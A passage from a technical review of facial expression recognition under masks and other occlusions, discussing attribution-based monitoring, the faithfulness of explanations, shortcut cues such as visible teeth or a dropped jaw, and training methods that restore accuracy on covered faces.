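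These figures measure how well the method detects a change, not how well it predicts a loss of accuracy. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives an example in which a model adds two numbers. In the training data, the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The attributions change, but the sums are distributed as before. If the right answer is still the sum, the model's accuracy stays the same.

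Masks would probably cause similar alarms. A mask changes what the network can get from the mouth in almost every picture, so the AUC could be close to 1 for any network. Abate and colleagues' RAF-DB network lost 45 points on masked faces after ordinary training and 8 after training on masks, and the monitor might give the same warning for both. The monitor can also miss a real loss, because the attributions stay the same if the inputs don't change but their relation to the labels does. Mougan Navarro's experiments use only tables of data, such as census records, so they don't show whether the method works on faces.

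### Whether explanations stay faithful when the data change

Attribution monitoring calculates attributions on covered faces, which may be unlike anything the network trained on. The method is useful only if those attributions still reflect what the network uses, and tests on text and images give reasons to doubt that they do.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained the language model BERT on one of six sets of reviews at a time and tested it on that set and two others. They used five attribution methods to pick the most important words, then measured how much removing those words weakened the prediction and how well keeping only those words preserved it. The scores often rose on unfamiliar reviews, where Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected them to fall.

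The rise was misleading. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, removing the words chosen by the attribution method DeepLift gave scores of 0.16 on other Yelp reviews, 0.21 on short film-review sentences and 0.23 on longer film reviews. Removing random words gave 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLift's lead over chance was 0.04 each time, so the whole increase came from predictions that were easier to change. In some cases, random words did as well as or better than those chosen by an attribution method. Only one method, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, consistently beat chance on both familiar and unfamiliar reviews.

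*Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations of an image classifier stay faithful under new conditions, and found that they became less so. The study used photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras at four locations, training a network on three and testing it on the fourth. The researchers made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, then blurred each picture and restored its pixels in order of relevance. If a heatmap is faithful, the network's score should rise quickly. The fidelity measure was 0.778 at familiar locations and 0.584 at new ones. With two training methods designed to cope with new conditions, fidelity dropped less but started lower, and for one of them it also ended lower, at 0.520. Some heatmaps highlighted tree branches even when the networks named the right animal.

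In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately introduced faults and checked whether attributions revealed them. In one test, every bird in the training pictures had a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest. The network learned to classify by background, and the attributions clearly showed this. Attributions were much less useful for finding wrong labels. After the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, attributions for the mislabelled pictures looked much like those from a network trained with the correct labels.

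In another test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer. With several methods that modify the backward calculation, including one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, the heatmaps hardly changed when the upper layers became random. Such a method could give two networks similar heatmaps even if those layers combined the eyes and mouth differently. The preview uses another form of relevance propagation, so it may not have this fault. A test would be to randomise the upper layers of an expression classifier and check whether A(¬mouth) changes as a share of the logit.

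Looking at heatmaps is not a reliable way to check a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared attributions for pictures of clothing from a network trained on clothing with those from networks trained on other things. Many of the maps looked alike, although for most methods their pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated. In a study, 54 people acting as quality testers rejected most faulty classifiers because the classifiers gave wrong answers, and made little use of the attributions. They were less sure about a classifier that relied on backgrounds, and some still recommended it for sale.

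The preview avoids part of this problem because it calculates relevance on uncovered faces, which the network should be suitably trained to handle. But it still has to predict what the network will do on a different picture. If the uncovered faces come from a new camera or a different group of people, the preview has both problems.

### The case for and against relevance

Relevance is attractive mainly because it requires no pictures of covered faces and no decision about how to draw them. One set of terms is enough to answer any query about the regions, and it can help explain a loss, which an accuracy figure for faces in sunglasses cannot do. Because the preview adds no object to the face, it may also help separate the effect of lost information from the effect of the mask itself. If the preview gives a happy logit of 1.8 and a drawn mask gives 0.9, the mask's appearance could account for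 the difference, provided the tracing is accurate.

For forecasting accuracy, though, relevance has little advantage over drawing a mask on the picture. Anyone who can calculate A(¬mouth) has the face, the position of the mouth and a working copy of the model, which is nearly everything needed to draw a mask and run the model again. Testing with a drawn mask is also closer to testing with a real one. A buyer who can only send pictures to a company's server can still test drawn masks, but can't trace relevance through the network. Checking whether tracing is accurate for a particular network also requires hiding the region and looking at the output, which removes most of the reason for tracing.

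A few runs with regions hidden can answer the same queries as relevance, so being able to answer many of them is a smaller benefit than it seems. Relevance is therefore most useful for finding out why a network fails once a direct test has shown that it does.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would use many networks, with several designs and several training runs of each. Some should be trained on masked faces so that the losses range from small to very large. Li and colleagues' tests of FRAP are a useful model because they cover different designs, random starts and stages of training, and use the true labels of the new data only to score the forecasts. The same procedure would work on faces.

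The photographs should show people who are not in any network's training data. Each person would pose every expression with their face uncovered, in a real mask, and in real sunglasses, and the researchers would then draw the same mask and sunglasses on the uncovered pictures. Nobody repeats an expression exactly, so each person's expression would differ slightly between the worn and drawn versions, and researchers should compare the average accuracy for each expression instead of individual pictures. This requires many people, because an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points with 100 faces per expression and about 5 points with 400.

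Each method would forecast each network's accuracy on each expression before anyone sees the results for worn coverings. The region hidden in the preview should match the covering. If researchers use some networks to adjust the scale of the preview, they should use the same networks to adjust the other methods, then test every method on different networks. The score would be the average difference, in percentage points, between the predicted and measured loss. A second score, for how well each method ranks the networks, would matter more to a buyer choosing between them.

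The main baseline is the logit on the uncovered face or, better, its lead over the next highest logit, because the answer changes only when that lead is gone. Chrysostomou and Aletras's results suggest adding a random baseline, such as the relevance left after dropping the same number of randomly chosen patches. A third baseline requires no calculation on the network. In the published tests, an opaque drawn mask removed 80 to 90% of an unprepared network's accuracy above the constant-answer level. For a network that scores 71% on FER2013, where always answering "happy" scores 25%, this rule predicts about 32% on masked faces. The rule comes from a few convolutional networks and may not hold for transformers, but a preview is worth calculating only if it forecasts the loss better than this rule does.

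The most informative test of the preview would use networks that are equally accurate on uncovered faces but differ widely on covered ones, like the 30 trained on CK+, because the rule of thumb gives them all the same forecast. If the preview identified the networks that fail on faces in real sunglasses, and did so better than a test with drawn sunglasses does, that would be a good reason to use it.

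## Whether dependence on the mouth or eyes is a shortcut

A classifier that fails on masked faces may depend on the mouth, but this is a fault only if it uses the wrong cue there. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but, when conditions change, points to the wrong label while still visible. If hidden cues also counted, every useful part of the face would be a shortcut, since a mask or a scarf can hide any of them. Finding a shortcut therefore requires faces on which the cue and the expression disagree, to test which of the two the classifier's prediction matches.

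### Three ways to depend on the mouth

A network may respond to part of the expression itself, such as the lip corners that a smile pulls up. This dependence is not a shortcut, even though the network fails when a mask hides the lips.

A network may use one detail, such as visible teeth, as a stand-in for the whole expression. If it treats teeth as a sign of happiness, it will recognize most smiles in photographs, but it will tend to miss the many smiles that don't show teeth and to mistake snarls and frightened grimaces for happiness.

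A classifier may also use something unrelated to expression, such as the background, the hair or the person's identity. *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) shows that a classifier trained to recognize gender in celebrity photographs used lipstick as its cue. An expression classifier could similarly learn to associate lipstick with happiness if people wearing it smiled more often in the training pictures.

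The invented networks below each use only one of these cues.

| Happy logit | Uses lip corners | Uses teeth | Uses lipstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad smile with teeth and lipstick | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Same face in a mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same smile with the teeth darkened | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Same smile with the lipstick removed | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Frightened grimace with teeth, no lipstick | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A mask lowers the happy logit from 4 to 0 in all three networks, so the drop alone can't show which cue a network uses. Dividing relevance among the eyes, the mouth and the rest doesn't show it either, because the mouth gets all the relevance in every network and A(¬mouth) is always 0.

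A small loss of accuracy when part of the face is covered does not prove that a network avoids shortcuts. A network that relied on the background could do well on masked faces, because a mask leaves the background visible, but fail when the camera moved.

### What the relevance patterns add

*Towards Symbolic XAI* examines relevance patterns for two of the seven expressions, happy and sad. The most relevant query is "mouth and not eyes" in the happy example and "eyes and not mouth" in the sad one. The query "eyes and mouth", which measures how much the two regions contribute jointly, has little relevance in either.

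The happy pattern suggests that the network doesn't need the eyes to use a smile, so sunglasses should do little harm to its recognition of smiling faces. We would expect this pattern from a network that has learned what smiles look like. But the mouth region includes the lips, the teeth and any lipstick, so all three networks in the table would show the same pattern.

According to the paper, the sad pattern arises because a sad person's mouth can look fairly neutral, which makes the eyes a better guide. This is plausible, although the Facial Action Coding System also links sadness to lowered lip corners. If the network really doesn't use them, it is missing useful evidence, but its accuracy on sad faces should also fall less when a mask hides the mouth. The interpretation depends largely on whether the "eyes" region includes the brows, where most of the upper-face movement in sadness occurs.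 If it doesn't, the network must be using the eyelids or the gaze.

The low joint relevance is more informative, because it would be large and negative if the network needed only one of the two regions. A value near zero suggests that the network adds the two contributions, so the eyes would not make up for a hidden mouth. However, the "eyes and mouth" value is the sum of the term for that pair and the term for all three regions, so a zero could also come from terms that cancel, such as +1 and −1.

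One face in the paper differs from the others in that its two largest terms are for the rest of the face alone and for the mouth together with the rest. "The rest" includes the cheeks and nose, which move with expression, but also the hair and background, which do not. The network could therefore be using raised cheeks or recognizing the photograph by its hairline. The second possibility is a real concern because the network had probably trained on most of FER2013. Putting the hair and background in a separate region would help to distinguish the two.

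Other evidence suggests that transformers sometimes use the edges of a picture. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025), a review, describes a comparison in which a vision transformer gave importance to the periphery of the image for certain expressions, while a network designed for expression recognition picked out more specific facial features.

*Towards Symbolic XAI* plots, for many happy and sad pictures, the relevance of each query for "happy" minus its relevance for "sad". The mouth without the eyes tends to favor "happy", and the eyes without the mouth tend to favor "sad", though slightly less clearly. The difference doesn't show how much of the effect comes from each logit. A mouth that adds 3 to the happy logit and nothing to the sad one gets the same score as a mouth that adds 1 to the happy logit and takes 2 from the sad one. Happy and sad are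 also an easy pair to tell apart, which the researchers chose because they are opposites. Masks typically make people confuse disgust and anger, or fear and surprise, and this analysis doesn't include any of those four expressions.

### Visible teeth

Relevance for the whole mouth can't separate teeth from lips, but comparing faces with and without visible teeth might. For *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) took 3,500 AffectNet pictures, 500 for each of seven expressions, and had one person mark whether the teeth were visible. They asked ten vision-language models to name the expression, and compared them with a vision transformer trained on expressions, the same trpakov network that scores 71% on FER2013.

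| Expression | Faces with visible teeth (of 500) | Share of all faces with visible teeth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 378 | 22 |
| Fear | 329 | 19 |
| Disgust | 309 | 18 |
| Surprise | 274 | 16 |
| Anger | 196 | 11 |
| Sadness | 146 | 8 |
| Neutral | 112 | 6 |

Teeth are a poor sign of happiness in this balanced set, since a program that answered "happy" whenever it detected them would be right 22% of the time. The same rule would be right about 38% of the time on FER2013, where happy faces are the largest group, if each expression showed teeth as often as it does in the balanced set. An excess of smiling photographs therefore makes a model more likely to learn this shortcut.

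Nearly all the models did worse when no teeth were visible. The best of them, which the paper calls GPT-4o but lists in its appendix as the smaller GPT-4o-mini, recognized 56% of faces with visible teeth and 45% of those without, with the seven expressions weighted equally. The specialized transformer fell from 46% to 39%.

These drops are weak evidence of a shortcut from teeth to happiness. The two groups contain different photographs, and faces with bared teeth probably show stronger expressions, which are easier for anyone to recognize. Also, a model that called every toothy face happy would average 14% over the seven expressions in the first group, not 56%, because it would get the frightened, disgusted and angry faces wrong.

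The model's mistakes about teeth provide more direct evidence. Tsangko and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to describe each face, including whether teeth were visible. When it reported teeth that the annotator had not seen, it nearly always answered "happiness", and it did so for every surprised face. Averaged over the expressions, it recognized 33% of these faces, compared with 42% when it correctly reported no teeth. Tsangko and colleagues conclude that the model infers a smile from the teeth and happiness from the smile.

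The model could equally have inferred the teeth from the emotion. The prompt asked for the emotion before the teeth, and a language model writes its answer in order, so writing "happiness" first may have led it to report teeth. The prompt also included a sample answer, which described a happy face with fully visible teeth. None of the other nine models received this part of the prompt. The group is also small, at about 90 faces judging by the published accuracy figures for teeth detection. The model named the right expression for 61% of them, so most were probably happy.

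In another analysis, Tsangko and colleagues used the features that GPT-4o-mini reported to predict its ratings of how pleasant each face looked, on a scale from −1 to 1. Raised eyebrows added 0.64 to the rating and visible teeth only 0.08. Because raised eyebrows also occur in fear, they are an odd sign of pleasantness and may be a more worrying cue than teeth. However, the features the model reported may not be the ones that determined its ratings.

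The drift towards "happiness" may also have little to do with faces. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) finds that such models confuse rare emotions with ones whose names appear more often in their training data. A model unsure about a face might then answer "happiness" because the word is common. The scoring method also matters. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that reading a model's rating from its written answer understates how well it judges facial emotion. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model by the standards of late 2026, and its behaviour may not carry over to newer ones.

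### Open mouths read as surprise

There is better evidence that networks use a different shortcut, the dropped jaw. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five networks, all trained on AffectNet, on photographs of children. On the largest collection, the networks identified the expression correctly about 69% of the time when the child's mouth was closed and 46% when it was open. Some of that gap came from a different mix of expressions in the two groups, but 10 to 21 points remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

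Of the networks' mistakes on open-mouthed faces, 65% were "surprise". On average, the networks classified 56% of frightened children as surprised and only 38% as frightened. Hallmen and colleagues used software to rate how far each jaw had dropped, divided the faces into three groups by that rating, and found that "surprise" answers increased with jaw drop. The average share of networks answering "surprise" was 7% in the group with the least jaw drop, 21% in the middle group and 51% in the group with the most. Parted lips had a much weaker link with that answer than a lowered jaw did.

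A dropped jaw is part of surprise, but it is also part of fear, and children open their mouths for many other reasons. A network that labels a face as surprised because of the jaw, regardless of the brows, is clearly substituting one cue for the whole expression. All five networks did this, which suggests that the cause is their shared training data rather than any one design. A mask could even correct some answers on such faces by hiding the jaw.

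The rest of the evidence may still be available inside the network. Hallmen and colleagues trained a new final layer on some of the children and left the other layers unchanged. On other children from the same collection, accuracy rose from 48–66% to 75–91%, depending on the network, so the earlier layers must have encoded more about the expressions than the original final layer used. But some of this gain is probably specific to the collection. When the researchers trained a final layer on three collections and tested it on a fourth, accuracy improved by at most 5 points on average, and two networks got worse.

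### Heatmaps compared with expression theory

If a network recognizes expressions properly, one might expect its heatmaps to match the places where the facial muscles move. Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, using twelve convolutional networks trained on posed pictures from five datasets. They tested each network only on people who were not in its training pictures. Eleven networks were right 80 to 84% of the time, and the twelfth was right 74% of the time.

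The researchers divided each picture into about 30 patches and used LIME, filling hidden patches with black, to estimate how much each patch mattered. Because faces differ in shape, they stretched every heatmap so that the eyes, nose and mouth fell in the same places, then averaged the maps for each network and expression. They kept only the most important areas and compared them with areas based on the action units for that expression, using intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 40, the score is 40 / 160 = 0.25.

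The average score was almost exactly that, 0.25. The score was 0.42 for disgust, where the networks concentrated on the nose and mouth, and between 0.18 and 0.24 for the other five expressions. The best network averaged 0.31 and the worst 0.21. The deeper networks, which were first trained on everyday photographs, emphasized the mouth for nearly every expression.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that the networks and people attend to different parts of the face. But they compared the networks with a theory and did not measure people's eye movements or answers. The theory also allows some choice. For example, their area for anger includes tightened lips, which other lists of action units leave out.

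Using the mouth for every expression also makes sense because a classifier has to choose between labels, and the absence of a smile is evidence that a face is not happy. The mouth can therefore matter for recognizing anger even if anger doesn't move it. The drawn areas contain only the movements that make up an expression, so a network that used other areas to rule out the alternatives would score poorly. Happiness scored only 0.19, partly because the networks concentrated on the mouth and ignored the lines around the nose, but such a narrow focus is hardly a shortcut.

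How researchers draw the areas can also decide the result. In *Domain-Specific Evaluation of Visual Explanations for Application-Grounded Facial Expression Recognition*, Finzel, Rieger and colleagues (2023) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to networks that detect single action units. For lowered brows on CK+ pictures, 58% of one network's positive relevance fell inside a rectangle around the expected area, but only 12% fell inside a tighter outline. Another network was fairly good at detecting parted lips, yet less than 4% of its relevance fell inside the outline for that movement. The network could have relied on something outside the outline, but they did not adjust for the size of the areas, and a small outline would contain little relevance even if the network spread it evenly over the face.

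People may not learn much from even a faithful heatmap. Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, asked 280 people to predict which expression a network would assign to each of 28 faces. The network had been trained on CK+, and the researchers chose the faces so that it was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the faces, and other groups also saw heatmaps made with LIME, SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) or the saliency map method. None of the heatmaps significantly improved the predictions, but with 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

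A written list of action units, such as "inner brow raised, lips parted", did help, but it may have given away the answer. The program that wrote the list had the network's expression scores among its inputs, so a reader could infer the label from the listed movements. People who can predict the answer from such a list have not necessarily learned which part of the picture produced it.

### People use the mouth too

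A network's dependence on the mouth may not be a fault, because people also depend on the mouth and do worse on masked faces. Tsangko and colleagues cite experiments in which viewers found open-mouthed smiles more pleasant and more arousing. People also supply the labels. If annotators more readily call a face happy when it shows teeth, a network that does the same has learned the labels correctly. Calling this a shortcut would then hold the network to a standard that the annotators don't meet.

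The usual reply is that hiding the mouth should be the test for a shortcut. People can still use the cheeks and eyes, and the British and Korean viewers recognized most happy faces in masks. The best CK+ network missed most masked happy faces, although results from eye strips suggest that enough evidence to recognize them was still visible.

A fair version of this test has to remove part of the face without adding an unfamiliar object to the picture. With a vision transformer, one could drop the patches that contain the mouth, then compare the model's accuracy with that of a second copy trained on faces without mouths. If the second copy scored 70% and the original 40%, the original would be failing to use information in the rest of the face that could raise its accuracy by 30 points.

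*Anatomy of a Feeling* reports a failure of this kind in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a vision-language model. On uncovered faces, many of its layers gave most of their attention to the face, particularly the mouth. When the researchers painted over the face, the model did not shift its attention to the body, where the remaining evidence was. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses. A model that ignores posture might also still use the eyes well when only the mouth is hidden.

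This test identifies networks that rely on too little of the face, which matters to anyone who wants to use them on masked faces, but it doesn't show whether that reliance is a shortcut. A network that uses only the lip corners would fail the test as badly as one that uses only teeth or lipstick.

### Edits that would separate the cases

A researcher can distinguish a shortcut from use of the expression itself by changing one cue and leaving everything else alone. For teeth, this means darkening them in a photograph of a smile without moving the lips. The network was using the smile if the happy logit stays high, and the teeth if it collapses. Adding teeth to an open-mouthed surprised face should make a network that relies on teeth classify the face as happy.

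*CounterFace* (2024), a paper on face recognition, lists three requirements for such edits: the picture must still look natural and show the same person, the intended change must appear, and nothing else may change. The third is the hardest to meet when hiding teeth, because most ways of hiding them also close the lips, which changes the expression. Darkened teeth may also look unnatural, so the researcher needs a control, such as darkening a patch of the same size on the forehead.

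The size of the change matters as well as its direction. Suppose that removing the whole mouth lowers the happy logit by 3.4. If darkening the teeth lowers the logit by 3, the network uses little else in the mouth. If darkening them lowers it by only 0.3, teeth are a minor cue, and most of what the network loses under a mask is evidence from the lips.

Computer-generated faces allow finer control. *Facing Asymmetry* (2024) uses them to test how expression classifiers respond when only the symmetry of the face changes. A researcher could test smiles the same way by generating one face in four versions, with the lip corners raised or level and the teeth visible or hidden. Suppose the happy logits are 4.5 with both cues, 4 with raised corners only, 1 with teeth only and 0.5 with neither. Raising the corners then adds 3.5 and showing the teeth adds 0.5, so the network relies mainly on the lip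 corners. The comparison is informative even though generated faces look different from photographs, because all four versions are generated.

Backgrounds need a different test, because the cue lies outside the face. The first step is to check whether backgrounds predict the labels in the dataset. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) did this for gender by training classifiers on a single feature of each photograph, such as its colors, background or objects. All three predicted gender well above chance, and objects predicted it best. For expressions, one could paint over every face in FER2013 and train a network on what is left. If its accuracy exceeded the 25% that comes from always answering "happy", the surroundings would contain usable cues. To find out whether a particular classifier uses them, one would then put the same face on different backgrounds and count how often the predicted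 expression changes.

Identity is harder to edit without altering the expression, but posed datasets allow a test that needs no editing. A researcher could train a network on only the happy pictures of some people and only the sad pictures of others, then show it each person with the opposite expression. If it kept giving each person the label from training, it would be recognizing the person, which would show that such a network can learn the shortcut. Checking an existing classifier would require knowing whose pictures it had trained on and with which labels.

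A planted shortcut can also test the relevance method. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses celebrity photographs in which an unrelated feature is correlated with the label, such as an added watermark or, in a task about blond hair, the person's gender. One could put a faint watermark on the chin of most happy faces in a training set and none of the others, train a network, and confirm that moving the watermark changes its predictions. If the relevance calculation counted the chin as part of the mouth, the mouth would score as high for this network as for one that relies on smiles. If the chin were a separate region, the scores for the two networks should differ.

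## What training on covered faces repairs

Training on masked faces can restore most of the accuracy lost to masks, but some of the recovery may come from using the shape of the mask. Barros and Sciutti found signs of this in *I Only Have Eyes for You*, using a small convolutional network called FaceChannel. They drew a mask on every AffectNet picture, fitting it to landmarks around the mouth, and kept the original valence and arousal labels.

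They scored it with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). Unlike an ordinary correlation, it penalizes scores that are on the wrong scale or consistently too high or low:

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²]

Here x stands for the network's scores and y for the labels. A CCC of 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose three faces have valences of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and a network gives them −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the CCC is 0.38. If the network's scores were all 0.3 higher, the CCC would be 0.25.

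| Training (CCC) | Uncovered: arousal | Uncovered: valence | Masked: arousal | Masked: valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered faces only | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Masked faces only | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Uncovered faces, then last convolutional layers retrained on masked ones | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Uncovered faces, then all layers retrained on masked ones | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

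(The running text of the paper swaps the last two scores in the bottom row.)

Retraining all the layers recovered nearly all of the loss in arousal and about four fifths of the loss in valence, but it also lowered the scores on uncovered faces. Valence on those faces fell by about a quarter, from 0.61 to 0.45, though Barros and Sciutti write that performance there is not much affected. Although a masked face contains less information, the retrained network did better on masked faces than on uncovered ones, apparently because it had adapted to masks.

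Part of the original drop may have been a problem of scale. If masks made the network give every face a similar score, the CCC would fall sharply even with the faces still ranked well. Rescaling the network's output would fix that without retraining.

### A mask that follows the jaw

Barros and Sciutti also made heatmaps for each network. The network trained on uncovered faces relied on the mouth and chin. Retraining only the last convolutional layers moved the emphasis to the eyes and cheeks. In the two networks whose layers were all trained on masked faces, the mask became a feature, perhaps because its outline shows whether the mouth is open. An open mouth is probably a useful clue to arousal, which might explain why arousal recovered almost completely.

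The maps are only suggestive, since they cover a few pictures and the researchers judged them by eye. The scores are also inconclusive. On masked faces, retraining all the layers gave a CCC 0.10 to 0.12 higher than retraining only the last ones. Some of this gain could come from the mask's outline, but retraining every layer can also teach the network to make better use of the eyes.

Whether this is adaptation or a new shortcut depends on what affects the outline of real masks. They stretch too, but their outline also depends on their size and on how the wearer has pulled them up. A network that had learned to treat a long mask as a sign of an open mouth would be relying on a shortcut, and it would misclassify a calm person in a large mask.

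A researcher could use the CK+ sequences to test whether the network relies on the mask's outline, because each sequence runs from a neutral face to a full expression. The test would compare results for masks fitted to each frame with results for a mask that stays one size throughout a sequence, large enough to cover the mouth at its widest. If the network did much worse with the fixed mask, it had been using the outline. Training on fixed masks would remove that cue.

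### Giving more weight to the visible parts

The first deep-learning methods for covered faces are designed to make the network ignore the covering. They divide the face into patches, compute features for each patch, and multiply those features by a weight between 0 and 1 before combining them. The network learns the weights during training, and a patch that shows only mask should get a low weight.

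*Landmark Guidance Independent Spatio-Channel Attention and Complementary Context Information* (Gera and Balasubramanian, 2020) describes three such networks. GACNN weights patches around facial landmarks. RAN crops regions from the picture itself, which slows it down when there are many crops. OADN concentrates its weights around the landmarks that a separate program has located with confidence. Landmark programs can fail on faces that are hard to see, and the paper's own network does not use one. It divides the features into 25 patches and learns a separate weight for every feature at every position.

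Their results on RAF-DB with drawn masks suggest that weighting is not enough by itself, because a network can't learn to ignore masks without seeing them in training. The network scored 89.0% on uncovered faces. On masked faces, it scored 49.5% after ordinary training, 75.7% after further training on masked faces, and 77.6% when it trained on masked faces from the start. The weighting mechanism was the same each time, so the difference of up to 28 points came from the training data.

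Gera and Balasubramanian conclude that training from scratch is better because a network trained on whole faces has to unlearn some of what it has learned. For FaceChannel, however, retraining the existing network worked better than starting with masked faces. The differences are small in both cases, and it remains an open question which approach is better.

A more recent network, ORSANet, gets its information about the face from outside. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Occlusion in FER*, use a segmentation program to label the parts of the face, and the resulting map adjusts the network's features at each position:

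new feature = γ × normalized feature + β

The values of γ and β depend on what the map shows at that position, so the network can treat a hand differently from a cheek. Facial landmarks then guide its attention. An extra penalty during training lowers the score of the highest-scoring wrong label, which should help the network tell similar expressions apart.

ORSANet scored 92.28% on the RAF-DB test set and 87.75% on the covered faces in it. Without the segmentation map, it scored 92.15% and 85.44%, so the map added 2.3 points on covered faces without lowering the overall score. On Occlu-FER, a collection of covered faces that Zhai and colleagues assembled, ORSANet scored 68.07% and the next best network, CLIPER, scored 67.61%, a difference of four faces out of 880.

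Zhai and colleagues also hid 10 to 30% of each RAF-DB picture. At 30%, ORSANet had lost 8.3 points of accuracy and EfficientFace, an older network, had lost 7.4, which contradicts their claim that ORSANet's accuracy fell least. ORSANet was still more accurate, at 84.0% against 80.9%. Accuracy on covered faces is the better measure, because a small loss may only mean that a network had less accuracy to lose.

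### Learning from a network that sees the whole face

In teacher-student training, one network sees the whole face and a second network, which sees only part of it, learns to imitate the first one's output. Georgescu and Ionescu (2020), in *Teacher-Student Training and Triplet Loss for Facial Expression Recognition under Occlusion*, used this for people in virtual-reality headsets. They blacked out the top half of each face for the student and trained it to minimize

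0.3 × error against the label + 0.7 × error against the teacher's probabilities

The probabilities contain more information than the label, but they are usually too close to 0 or 100% to help much. The method therefore divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 2, for example, changes probabilities of 70.5% for happy, 26% for neutral and 3.5% for sad to about 55%, 33% and 12%. The student then learns that this happy face looked more neutral than sad, even though the eyes are covered in its input.

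Georgescu and Ionescu also tried a second method, which trains the student to represent a half-hidden face much as the teacher represents whole faces with the same expression. They got their best results by combining the two methods. The figures below are for the VGG-face network on FERPlus.

| Accuracy on FERPlus (%) | Top half hidden | Bottom half hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole faces | 68.9 | 48.3 |
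| Trained on half faces | 81.3 | 70.2 |
| Trained on half faces with a teacher | 82.8 | not tested |

The same network scored 84.8% on whole faces. With the top half hidden, training on half faces added 12 points, which left the network 3.5 points below its whole-face score, and using a teacher added only another 1.5. With the bottom half hidden, training added 22 points but still left the network almost 15 points below its whole-face score. Even after training, the network recognized expressions less accurately from the upper half of the face than from the lower half.

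### Hard coverings with an uncovered reference

Training on covered faces can make a network worse at uncovered ones, as it did with FaceChannel. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Occlusion-Robust Facial Expression Recognition via Clean-Anchored Hard Occlusion Fine-Tuning*, try to prevent this by showing the network both versions of each face. They train a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, in three stages. The first uses ordinary pictures, some with small random areas erased. The second adds black rectangles over various parts of the face. The third uses rectangles chosen to be difficult. When this stage covers a face, it hides the nose and mouth together 35% of the time, the mouth 20%, the eyes 20%, and half the face or a random area otherwise.

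During the third stage, a frozen copy of the network from the second stage acts as the teacher. It sees only the version of the face without the rectangle. The student minimizes the sum of four terms:

- its error against the label on the uncovered face
- its error against the label on the covered face, weighted 0.4 to 0.8
- its distance from the teacher's probabilities on the uncovered face, weighted 0.6
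- the distance between its probabilities on the covered face and the teacher's on the uncovered one, weighted 0.25

The first and third terms keep the network from losing its ability to recognize expressions on uncovered faces. The teacher is used only during training, so the finished network runs as fast as any other ResNet-18.

| Accuracy on RAF-DB, mean of five runs (%) | Uncovered | Rectangle over nose and mouth | Real coverings |
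|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 89.3 | 68.7 | 86.1 |
| Second stage | 89.5 | 76.1 | 86.4 |
| Third stage without the teacher | 89.2 | 74.2 | 85.7 |
| Third stage with the teacher | 90.1 | 77.4 | 87.4 |

Accuracy on uncovered faces rose slightly. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, since accuracy on these faces reached 89.7% when the third stage used only uncovered faces and the teacher. Harder coverings did not help by themselves, because without the teacher the third stage made the network worse on all three tests.

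The gain was almost 9 points under the black rectangle but only 1.3 on real coverings. In the main run, the network recognized 642 of the 734 faces with real coverings after the third stage and 632 after the first. That difference is not statistically significant once Zhao and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons. On covered AffectNet faces, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 63.8%. This difference is significant, but it comes from one run of each kind.

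The rectangle has an advantage over a drawn mask because it always covers the same part of the picture, so its shape can't show how far the jaw has dropped. The fully trained network was still 12.7 points less accurate with the rectangle than without it. Abate and colleagues' RAF-DB network, which was trained on masks fitted to the face, lost only 8 points. Fitted masks would be expected to cause a smaller loss if they revealed part of the expression, but the networks and the covered areas also differ, and Gera and Balasubramanian's network lost 11 points with fitted masks.

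### Rebuilding what the covering hides

Another approach is to fill in the covered part of the face before classifying the expression. Early versions used inpainting, which generates details of skin and lips that the classifier doesn't need. Newer versions reconstruct only the network's internal representation of the covered area.

Seo and Ko (2026), in *Text-Guided Feature Completion in the CLIP Embedding Space*, do this with CLIP, the general model trained on pictures and text. They leave CLIP unchanged and train a small add-on called TeCoRe. CLIP divides the face into 576 patches and describes each with a list of numbers, t. The add-on estimates how visible each patch is, as a number g between 0 and 1, and computes a replacement description, R. It then blends the two:

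new description = g × t + (1 − g) × R

A fully visible patch keeps its original description, and a fully hidden one gets the replacement. For training, Seo and Ko cover 10 to 50% of each picture with random rectangles and train the add-on to reproduce the descriptions CLIP produced for the same patches before the rectangles were added. The add-on can only predict what usually goes with the visible parts, so it can't recover a smile that only the mouth showed.

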